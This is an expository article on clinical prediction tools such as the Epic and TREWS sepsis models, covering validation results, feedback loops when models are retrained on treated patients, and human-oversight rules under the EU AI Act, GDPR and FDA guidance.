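In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis, so it missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

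A correct alert also helps only if staff have not already acted. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to check 38 patients with alerts for each such patient they found.

The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, which made this problem worse. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on the order can look accurate while adding nothing to what the doctor knows. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

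### A better model that still raises many alerts

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

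| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch far fewer than 60% of the sepsis cases there.

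The last two rows of the table differ so much because one counts patients and the other counts alerts. A typical Michigan patient received 93 scores during a stay, and each score above the threshold can trigger another alert. Some of these alerts come days before the sepsis, and many concern patients who never develop it. The last row is closer to what a nurse experiences and better measures alert burden, the work and interruption that alerts cause. Using software to silence repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces their number, but the researchers found that the remaining alerts were still mostly false.

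Staff who see mostly false alerts may stop looking at them. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes this low rate to workload and alert fatigue as well as to the model's errors.

The second version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless blood count results are back. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42% of all cases.

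But the new version seems to give clinicians more information they don't already have. Depending on the site, its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. The study did not measure whether patients did better as a result.

### TREWS: asking clinicians to confirm or dismiss

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts clinicians to evaluate each alert and record whether they think the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use over two years at five hospitals, where it raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 visits. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, though only 53% within an hour, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. At the clinicians' suggestion, the version at one hospital raised an alert only after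 a sign of organ damage. This should reduce false alarms but will delay some warnings.

Adams and colleagues published the main evaluation in 2022. They studied patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for differences between the patients, in-hospital mortality was about 18% lower in the group with prompt confirmation. The trade magazine 24x7 later wrote that the technology had reduced mortality by 18%.

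The study can't show that, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. It compared fast and slow responses to the tool, and some patients are easier to recognise than others. Suppose the alerts have no effect, 500 patients have typical sepsis with a 10% risk of death, and another 500 have confusing symptoms with a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the typical cases but only 40% of the confusing ones.

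| | Typical cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

Mortality is 24% lower when confirmation is prompt, although neither the alert nor the confirmation saved anyone. Statistical adjustment can remove this difference only if the records show which cases were confusing. A prompt response may also indicate a well-staffed ward, which would help patients in other ways.

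A randomised trial avoids this problem, but few researchers have run one. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care had looked beyond accuracy. In one of the three, a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, about 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. Faster treatment doesn't guarantee that more patients survive, however.

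In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared a sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS. HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) identifies the cleared product as TREWS. The supporting study covered 7,732 visits to four hospitals. The tool flagged 185 of the 233 patients with sepsis (79.4%) within 24 hours of its onset. The study's target required the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 80%, so the tool missed it. For patients without sepsis, the tool met the same target and never flagged 89.5% of them. Only 11.7% of individual flags were correct. The FDA based its clearance on all the evidence together and took into account that only 3% of the patients had sepsis.

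### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A sepsis alert is meant to prompt treatment that prevents the predicted sepsis, which makes the prediction wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The tool flags 150 patients, including 80 of the 100, and treatment prevents sepsis in half of those 80.

| | Without early treatment | In the hospital's records |
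|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 80 of 150 | 40 of 150 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 of 850 | 20 of 850 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | 53% | 27% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The tool has prevented 40 cases of sepsis, but the records make it look much less accurate than it is. If treatment had prevented all 80 cases, the tool's recorded precision and sensitivity would both be zero. A hospital that judged it only on these figures might switch it off.

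Retraining the model on these records can undo its benefit. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between the 150 flagged patients and the alert threshold is 30%. The retrained model gives such patients a 27% risk, so it raises no alerts for them. The following year, without the early treatment, 80 out of 150 develop sepsis instead of 40. If the hospital retrains the model on that year's records, the score rises back to 53% and the alerts resume. The model would alternate between working and failing each time the hospital retrained it.

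With a threshold of 20%, the alerts continue and the score settles at 27%. This score is well calibrated by the usual definition, since 27% of these patients develop sepsis when staff respond to the alert. But a doctor may mistake it for the risk if staff do nothing, which is 53%, and decide that the patient can wait.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem mathematically. Treatment prompted by the old score changes the outcomes in the records, so a new score fitted to those records is miscalibrated once it replaces the old one.

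Perdomo and colleagues had introduced a broader term in 2020, performative prediction, for predictions that can influence the outcomes they predict. They studied what happens when developers repeatedly replace a model with the one that best fits the data collected while it was in use. In the sepsis example, this process settles on one model with a threshold of 20% but not with 30%. Even when it settles, the final model fits the data it helps to produce but may not prevent the most sepsis.

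### When a false alarm becomes a positive case

The opposite error occurs when a false prediction creates evidence that it was right. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive care patient will die. If doctors believe it and switch from treatment to palliative care, the patient may die, and the prediction will then appear correct in the records.

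A false sepsis alert can cause a patient to be labelled as having sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues, like many researchers, counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient had organ dysfunction and clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt clinicians to do both, so a patient whose organs are failing for another reason can be counted as a sepsis case. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

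Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 patients, 20 of the 70 false alarms become recorded cases in this way. If treatment prevented nothing, the records would show sepsis in 100 of the 150 flagged patients, a precision of 67% instead of the true 53%. If treatment instead prevented 40 of the real cases, the records would show 60 cases among the flagged patients and 20 among the others. The two errors would nearly cancel out in the apparent sensitivity, which would be 75% instead of the true 80%, so a hospital that monitored only sensitivity would see little sign of either.

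Clinicians' verdicts have a similar weakness if developers use them as labels for retraining. A clinician who confirms a TREWS alert may be agreeing out of automation bias. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated, but when physicians reviewed records afterwards in the study for the FDA, only about 19% of flagged patients had sepsis near the time of a flag. The hospitals and the rules for raising alerts may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure how often clinicians wrongly agreed. But if staff become more inclined to agree with a tool over time, as radiologists did with the clot-detection software, its recorded precision will rise even if the model has not improved.

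### Simulating years of retraining

Adam and colleagues simulated the effect on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They used the records of 31,269 patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. The simulation worked like this:

1. Train a model on early patients, and set the threshold so that it wrongly flags 20% of survivors.
2. Apply it to new patients, and change the label of every wrongly flagged survivor to "died".
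3. Retrain the model on the altered records and reset the threshold so that the false-positive rate again appears to be 20%.
4. Measure the real false-positive rate on separate patients whose labels nobody has altered, then repeat.

The labels deteriorate quickly. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die, and the model wrongly flags 180 of the 900 survivors. The altered records therefore list 280 deaths, although 180 of those patients survived.

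With each update, the real false-positive rate rose, but the AUC hardly changed. The AUC measures only the order of patients' scores, and the false labels raised many scores together without changing their order much. A hospital that checked only the AUC would not have noticed the growing number of false alarms.

In a version that followed the patients year by year, a model left unchanged since 1997 did better than one retrained on the altered records but worse than one retrained on correct records, so refusing to update also has a drawback.

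The simulation is designed to show the worst case, in which doctors believe every prediction and every wrongly flagged patient counts as a death. When simulated doctors followed only some of the predictions, the false-positive rate rose more slowly. Adam and colleagues also tried having the simulated doctors trust the model less as its false-positive rate increased. This helped with one type of model but not with another, because the second model's rising threshold made it look better on the old patients used to set the level of trust.

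A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined which of developers' choices make the problem worse. More complex networks deteriorated faster because they could fit the false labels more closely. Frequent updates did little additional harm if developers kept all the old data, but much more if they retrained only on recent patients. This trade-off is difficult because recent data are the most useful when medical practice has changed.

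The follow-up also gives some support for human review. One model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, but simulated reviewers corrected half of these errors, chosen at random. Another used a stricter threshold and wrongly flagged 10%, without review. Both began with roughly the same number of false labels, but the model with reviewers deteriorated less. This is probably because a stricter threshold removes only borderline errors and leaves the confident ones, whereas random corrections restore some true labels among every kind of patient. Real reviewers may help less because they tend to miss the same kinds of error repeatedly.

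Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated hospitals that act on a model's predictions, using data on 130,000 intensive care admissions in two health systems. HealthDay (2023) reports that a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after retraining. Unlike in Adam and colleagues' simulation, this loss can occur even when the model is right. If a correct warning saves a very sick patient, the new data contain a survivor who looks just like the patients who died, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish survivors from those who die.

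One model can also distort the data that another learns from. The researchers tested what happened when a hospital introduced models one after another, or used two at once. For example, if a tool that predicts kidney injury leads staff to treat patients earlier, fewer of those patients may die, and a model that predicts death will then learn from the altered outcomes.

### Patients nobody checks

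Selective labels cause a third kind of error. Clinicians evaluate TREWS alerts but are not asked to evaluate patients without one. Some missed cases become obvious when the patient gets worse. Others are never recorded as sepsis, because the usual definition requires a culture and antibiotics. If a patient dies of sepsis that nobody recognised or treated, the model's score for that patient may count as a correct negative.

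Online platforms have the same problem with content moderation, since they learn whether a post was harmful only if a person reviews it. Suppose a quarter of posts of some new type are harmful, but the first four that moderators review are all harmless, which happens about 32% of the time. Software that sends only suspicious-looking posts for review may then classify this type as safe and never send another one for review.

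Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose an algorithm that takes account of what a review would teach the model. For each new post, it makes a provisional decision to keep or remove the post and then decides whether to put it in the queue for human review. It balances three costs:

- mistakes caused by a model that has learned from a biased selection of posts
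- mistakes on individual posts that nobody reviews
- delay when the queue is long.

The algorithm can therefore send a post to a moderator because a mistake on it would be serious, or because its label would help determine how to treat similar posts. It sends fewer posts for review when the queue is long, as Saketos and colleagues' system does, but it also allows for the delay in receiving the labels it learns from. Lykouris and Weng prove that their algorithm is close to the best possible under the assumptions of their mathematical model.

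A hospital could borrow this idea by asking clinicians to assess some unflagged patients for whom the model's predictions are very uncertain. But a sepsis patient can't wait in a queue, and a clinician's opinion is a less reliable label than a moderator's ruling on whether a post breaks a platform's rules.

### Ways to get better data, and their costs

The simplest precaution is to leave every flagged patient out of the data for retraining. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, this worked better than several sophisticated methods for finding false labels, some of which did no better than chance. But in the example with 1,000 patients, it would leave only 20 cases of sepsis in the new data, none of them the kind that the model is good at recognising, so the developers would also need to keep the original training data.

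A blind second review can show whether clinicians would have reached the same conclusion without the tool. An independent physician reads the record with the alert and the first clinician's verdict removed. In the study for the FDA, software first ruled out visits with no sign of infection and related organ damage. Physicians then judged the possible cases of sepsis and a sample of the excluded visits, without knowing which visits the software had ruled out. Blind review takes expert time, and it can't recover cases that treatment prevented. The treatments in the record may also reveal what the first clinician thought.

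As with triage nurses, recording clinicians' opinions before they see the prediction would help measure the tool's influence. Adam and colleagues suggest doing this for a random sample of patients and asking the clinicians again just after they see it. They also suggest leaving cases with unreliable predictions out of the retraining data.

Random audits of unflagged patients address selective labels, but missed cases are rare. In the example, 20 of the 850 unflagged patients develop sepsis, or about 2.4%. A hospital would have to check about 126 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. It could check a larger share of patients with scores just below the threshold, as long as it also checked some with very low scores and accounted for the uneven sampling.

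Withholding some alerts at random, as in the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial, gives the clearest evidence because it shows what happens to similar patients without the tool. Withholding them is harder to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts work. Suppose a hospital flags 1,500 patients and withholds the alerts for 150 of them. About 80 of the 150 would develop sepsis, so the hospital could estimate the true precision as 53%, give or take 8 percentage points. But 40 of those 80 would have avoided sepsis if staff had seen the alert. Withholding alerts only near the threshold, where the benefit is smallest, would do less harm but would provide little information about patients with high scores. A hospital introducing a new tool could instead start on randomly chosen wards, an approach the TriageGO evaluation did not use.

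Asking clinicians why they overrode an alert can help developers interpret the data. "Already on antibiotics" means the alert came too late to be useful, while "recovering from surgery" suggests something other than sepsis triggered it. Social workers' reasons for overriding a risk score can be just as informative. But giving a reason takes more clicks, and tired staff may choose whichever one is at the top of the list. A reason also shows only what the clinician believed, so developers still need to find out what happened to the patient.

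Causal modelling tries to estimate the risk a patient would have had without treatment. In the simplest case, the formula is

risk without treatment = observed risk / (1 − share of cases prevented).

If treatment prevents half the cases, the observed 27% becomes the correct 53%. Developers who wrongly assume that it prevents only 30% get 38%. The estimate is therefore only as accurate as the evidence about the treatment's effect, and that effect will also vary between patients. Estimating it from hospital records is difficult because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first. Adam and colleagues consider some of the solutions that Liley and colleagues proposed impractical because they require a model of the treatments.

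Causal modelling also requires the hospital to know which patients the tool affected. Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking this promptly. A log would need to record each score, the model version, whether anyone saw the alert, and what they did next.

### When to update, and how

A model that nobody updates can deteriorate through drift, a change in patients, medical practice or record-keeping that makes old patterns less reliable. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* estimated this deterioration in a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six simulated years, 2018 to 2023, the model had an average AUC of 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. Without retraining, the model performed worst between 2020 and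 2022, during the pandemic.

Monitoring for drift is harder once staff act on the scores, because a fall in precision could mean the model has got worse or the treatment is working. It helps to also monitor inputs, such as patients' ages and the share of missing blood tests, as well as how often the tool raises alerts and how quickly treatment follows. The tool may well be succeeding if precision falls while the inputs stay the same and treatment speeds up, but drift is more likely if precision drops on the day a laboratory changes its equipment.

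A hospital can limit the damage from a bad update by introducing the new version in stages. The new model first runs silently alongside the old one, then goes live on a few wards, and finally replaces the old one everywhere. Epic's original model ran silently after the second version took over the alerts, which let Wong, Currey and colleagues compare the two. A silent test can reveal technical faults and poor accuracy, but not how the new model will change treatment, because nobody sees its output. The stage with a few live wards is therefore essential. Staging delays the benefits of a better model and means that staff on different wards see different scores for similar patients.

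In the United States, the FDA also has a say in how manufacturers update these tools. A manufacturer normally has to consider whether each significant change to a cleared device needs a new application. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists certain future changes in advance. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance says that a plan should have three parts:

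- a description of the planned changes, for example retraining on data from new hospitals
- a protocol for collecting the data, retraining and testing the model, and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another.

Such a plan protects patients from feedback only if its tests use sound labels. A rule allowing any update with a stable AUC would have permitted every step of the decline in Adam and colleagues' first simulation. A rule requiring at least 40% precision on recent patients would reject the successful tool in the sepsis example, whose precision appears to be 27%. Under a better protocol, the manufacturer would test each update against independently reviewed cases and explain how it accounts for patients treated after an alert.

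The public summary of the FDA's clearance for Bayesian Health's tool describes a plan to monitor the tool's performance after launch, investigate any decline and inform users. The summary mentions no change control plan, and it does not explain how the company will tell whether a decline comes from a less accurate model or from successful treatment.

Hospitals may not be doing much monitoring themselves. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" at that point, which goes further than the evidence, because some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies did not mention. Without such arrangements, a nurse who notices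 that the alerts have changed may have nobody to tell. The reviewers propose a six-point checklist covering a tool from design to maintenance.

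## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act will require many hospitals and public agencies to assign someone to oversee their decision support tools. The Act became law in 2024, and its heaviest duties concern AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies mainly to the "provider", the company that supplies the system, and Article 26 to the "deployer", the organisation that uses it.

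### What the provider must build in

*Article 14*, whose official text is on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. PRAIM's delayed warning was built into the software, and Penda's coaching is an example of a measure for the deployer.

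The provider must also enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table come from tools in earlier sections.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice faults | Knowing that Epic's second sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that a wrong suggestion can sway even an experienced radiologist |
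| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that a score of 20 from Allegheny's tool is a rank, not a 20% risk |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Giving a patient a more urgent triage level than the tool recommends |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Switching off a faulty triage tool and going back to the standard scale |

The clause on automation bias requires little beyond awareness, which may not prevent the bias, since planted errors misled even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' experiment. Article 14 has no matching clause on automation neglect, although clinical officers in Kenya fully followed only a fifth of AI Consult's red alerts.

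Article 14 doesn't require a person to look at every case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where two competent people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities from this. A design like CoDoC's, in which the model decides some cases alone, might therefore comply if staff monitor it closely. But Article 14 also requires that people be able to override the output "in any particular situation", and it's hard to see how they could do that without seeing the case.

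### What the hospital or agency must do

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Authority matters because permission to override isn't always enough, as suggested by the pressure some Allegheny screeners felt.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, check that any input data they control are relevant and representative, and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities.

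Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise. That is long enough for sepsis, which usually becomes apparent within days, but not for interval cancers, which can take two years or more to appear. A screening programme that deleted its logs after six months could not find out what scores the missed cancers had received, unless it had stored those scores elsewhere.

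Deployers must also tell people when they use a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses to make or support decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in some decisions that seriously affect them. Families in Allegheny, by contrast, may not know their scores.

### Which triage tools count as high-risk

A tool can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include classifying emergency calls, dispatching ambulances and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives draft examples:

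- Software that ranks emergency department patients is high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment.
- So is software that listens to an emergency call for signs of a life-threatening condition, as the Copenhagen cardiac arrest model did.
- Software that only transcribes calls, books appointments or estimates recovery times for bed planning falls outside this use.

None of the examples concerns choosing which families to investigate, so they leave the status of a tool like Allegheny's unclear.

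The product route covers medical devices that need approval from an independent assessor. These are roughly Class IIa devices and above, including software that analyses scans to diagnose disease, according to the lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026). A triage tool can fall under both routes. If it does, its provider must comply with both the AI Act and the medical device rules, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026).

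A provider can't avoid the high-risk class by having a clinician review the output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft, the classification depends on what the system is for, which a person's involvement doesn't change.

These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding. According to the draft, a hospital that turns another company's general-purpose language model into an emergency triage tool may take on the provider's duties as well as its own.

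### A postponement until 2027 and 2028

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them shortly before the first ones were due to apply.

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

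The reason given in the law is delays in setting up national authorities and in writing the technical standards that set out how providers can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one of the standards for high-risk systems as published, the one on quality management.

If a tool is on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private hospital could keep using an unchanged older tool indefinitely. This gives providers a reason to avoid major updates, even where patients or medical practice have changed.

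### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Such decisions can be based on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

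A tool that only makes recommendations may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, even if a person takes the final decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

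The Court wanted to close a gap. The lender couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the lender's decision.

The ruling concerned a company that sells scores to others, and the Court did not specify how strongly a decision must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. If the ruling extends to hospitals, a nurse's signature on a triage level may not be enough to keep a tool outside Article 22. This creates a conflict with accuracy. When a tool is better than the people using it, they make fewer mistakes by following it more often, but the more consistently they follow it, the more the score looks like the decision.

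If a screening programme adopted AITIC's AI strategy, no human would read low-scoring mammograms. Article 22 of the GDPR would then apply if a "normal" result significantly affects the woman, which seems hard to deny for the few who have cancer.

### The American test: can a clinician check the reasoning?

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can exempt software from medical device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets this exemption, which Congress created in 2016. The software must pass four tests, one of which excludes anything that analyses medical images, so mammography models can't qualify. The fourth test, which the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes, requires that the software let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations.

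The law firm Frier Levitt says that, to pass, the software or its labelling should state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A list of inputs could help clinicians avoid counting evidence twice, because they can see what the score already includes. But a general description of a neural network won't explain why a particular patient got a high score.

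The current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, makes urgency part of the fourth test. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the FDA's view that software for time-critical decisions might not allow an independent review. This is sensible, since a dispatcher who has 20 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest can't study the basis for an alert. But Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't said which decisions are time-critical, so the makers of emergency triage tools can't be sure whether their tools meet the test. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

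The American test has the same weakness as Article 14, because software can pass it without anyone showing that clinicians review its recommendations or catch its errors.

### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are poor at the oversight these policies rely on. Earlier experiments had found that people often can't tell good advice from bad, and more recent studies of radiologists and health workers suggest the same.

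Green's second argument is that these policies make faulty tools look safe and shift the blame for them. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person always decides. When something goes wrong, that person is the obvious one to blame, even though managers chose the tool and set the workload. A nurse can be blamed for following a bad recommendation or for overriding a good one. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

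Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then to submit both claims to public review before adopting the tool.

Such evidence could come from a trial on past cases with known answers. Suppose a tool is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers correct 40 of its 100 mistakes but also reverse 60 of its correct recommendations. These 100 overrides look like active oversight, but they reduce accuracy from 90% to 88%. If all errors are equally serious, the agency should change the oversight or drop it.

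The AI Act comes closest to Green's proposal in Article 27, which requires public bodies and some others to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe the oversight measures, but it doesn't have to show that they work.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Accountability is another reason to involve a person, besides accuracy. Somebody has to answer for a decision to send an investigator to a family's home, and a model can't be disciplined or questioned in court. Green could reply that holding a person responsible is fair only if they had enough time, information and authority to decide differently. That is a good argument for holding managers and suppliers responsible too, but someone must still be able to give reasons for the decision.

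The ability to challenge a decision also depends on people. Where Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions under a contract or with consent, it guarantees the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A person who reviews a complaint is better placed to judge a decision than one who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, because they have a specific objection to examine and often new facts, such as a parent's evidence that an old allegation was false. This supports a right of appeal more than it supports routine review of every case.

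The strongest reply concerns cases the model was not built for. Most experiments test people on ordinary cases, where a good model is hard to beat, so they are weak evidence of how well people handle a patient with a very rare disease or a fault in the data. Allegheny's screeners were less likely to follow the score when a technical fault had made it wrong. But rare failures are the hardest to stay alert for, and a nurse who has seen 500 sound recommendations may not look closely at the next one. An agency could test this alertness by planting errors in a training exercise. Green's demand for evidence still stands, but the evidence should cover unusual cases and appeals as well as average accuracy.

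### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

The design of a form can weaken oversight even where staff have full authority to disagree. The UK Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool. In a decision by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office describes IPIC as part of a programme of "business rules". These rules use set conditions to recommend the next immigration action to consider, which the Home Office says saves staff from searching for their next case.

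The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool, including training materials. They mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it.

This makes it harder to reject a recommendation than to accept it. Suppose an official spends five minutes on each case and another five explaining each rejection. In a seven-hour day, the official could finish 84 cases by accepting every recommendation, but only 70 by rejecting one in five. An official with a daily target would therefore have a reason to accept doubtful recommendations. The official would also know that only rejections leave a written explanation for a manager to criticise.

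Another problem is that a manager can read in the records why officials rejected recommendations, but can't tell whether they accepted the others after careful thought or without looking. Reasons for rejections are still useful to developers, so dropping the requirement would lose information. The Home Office could instead ask for a brief reason either way, or for reasons on a random sample of acceptances. As with triage nurses, it could also have officials record their own view first, at least in cases where a mistake could lead to deportation.

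The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, and even if it did, it wouldn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. Data protection law covers automated decisions of any kind, and a 2025 UK law treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Computer Weekly reports that in August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second Home Office tool.
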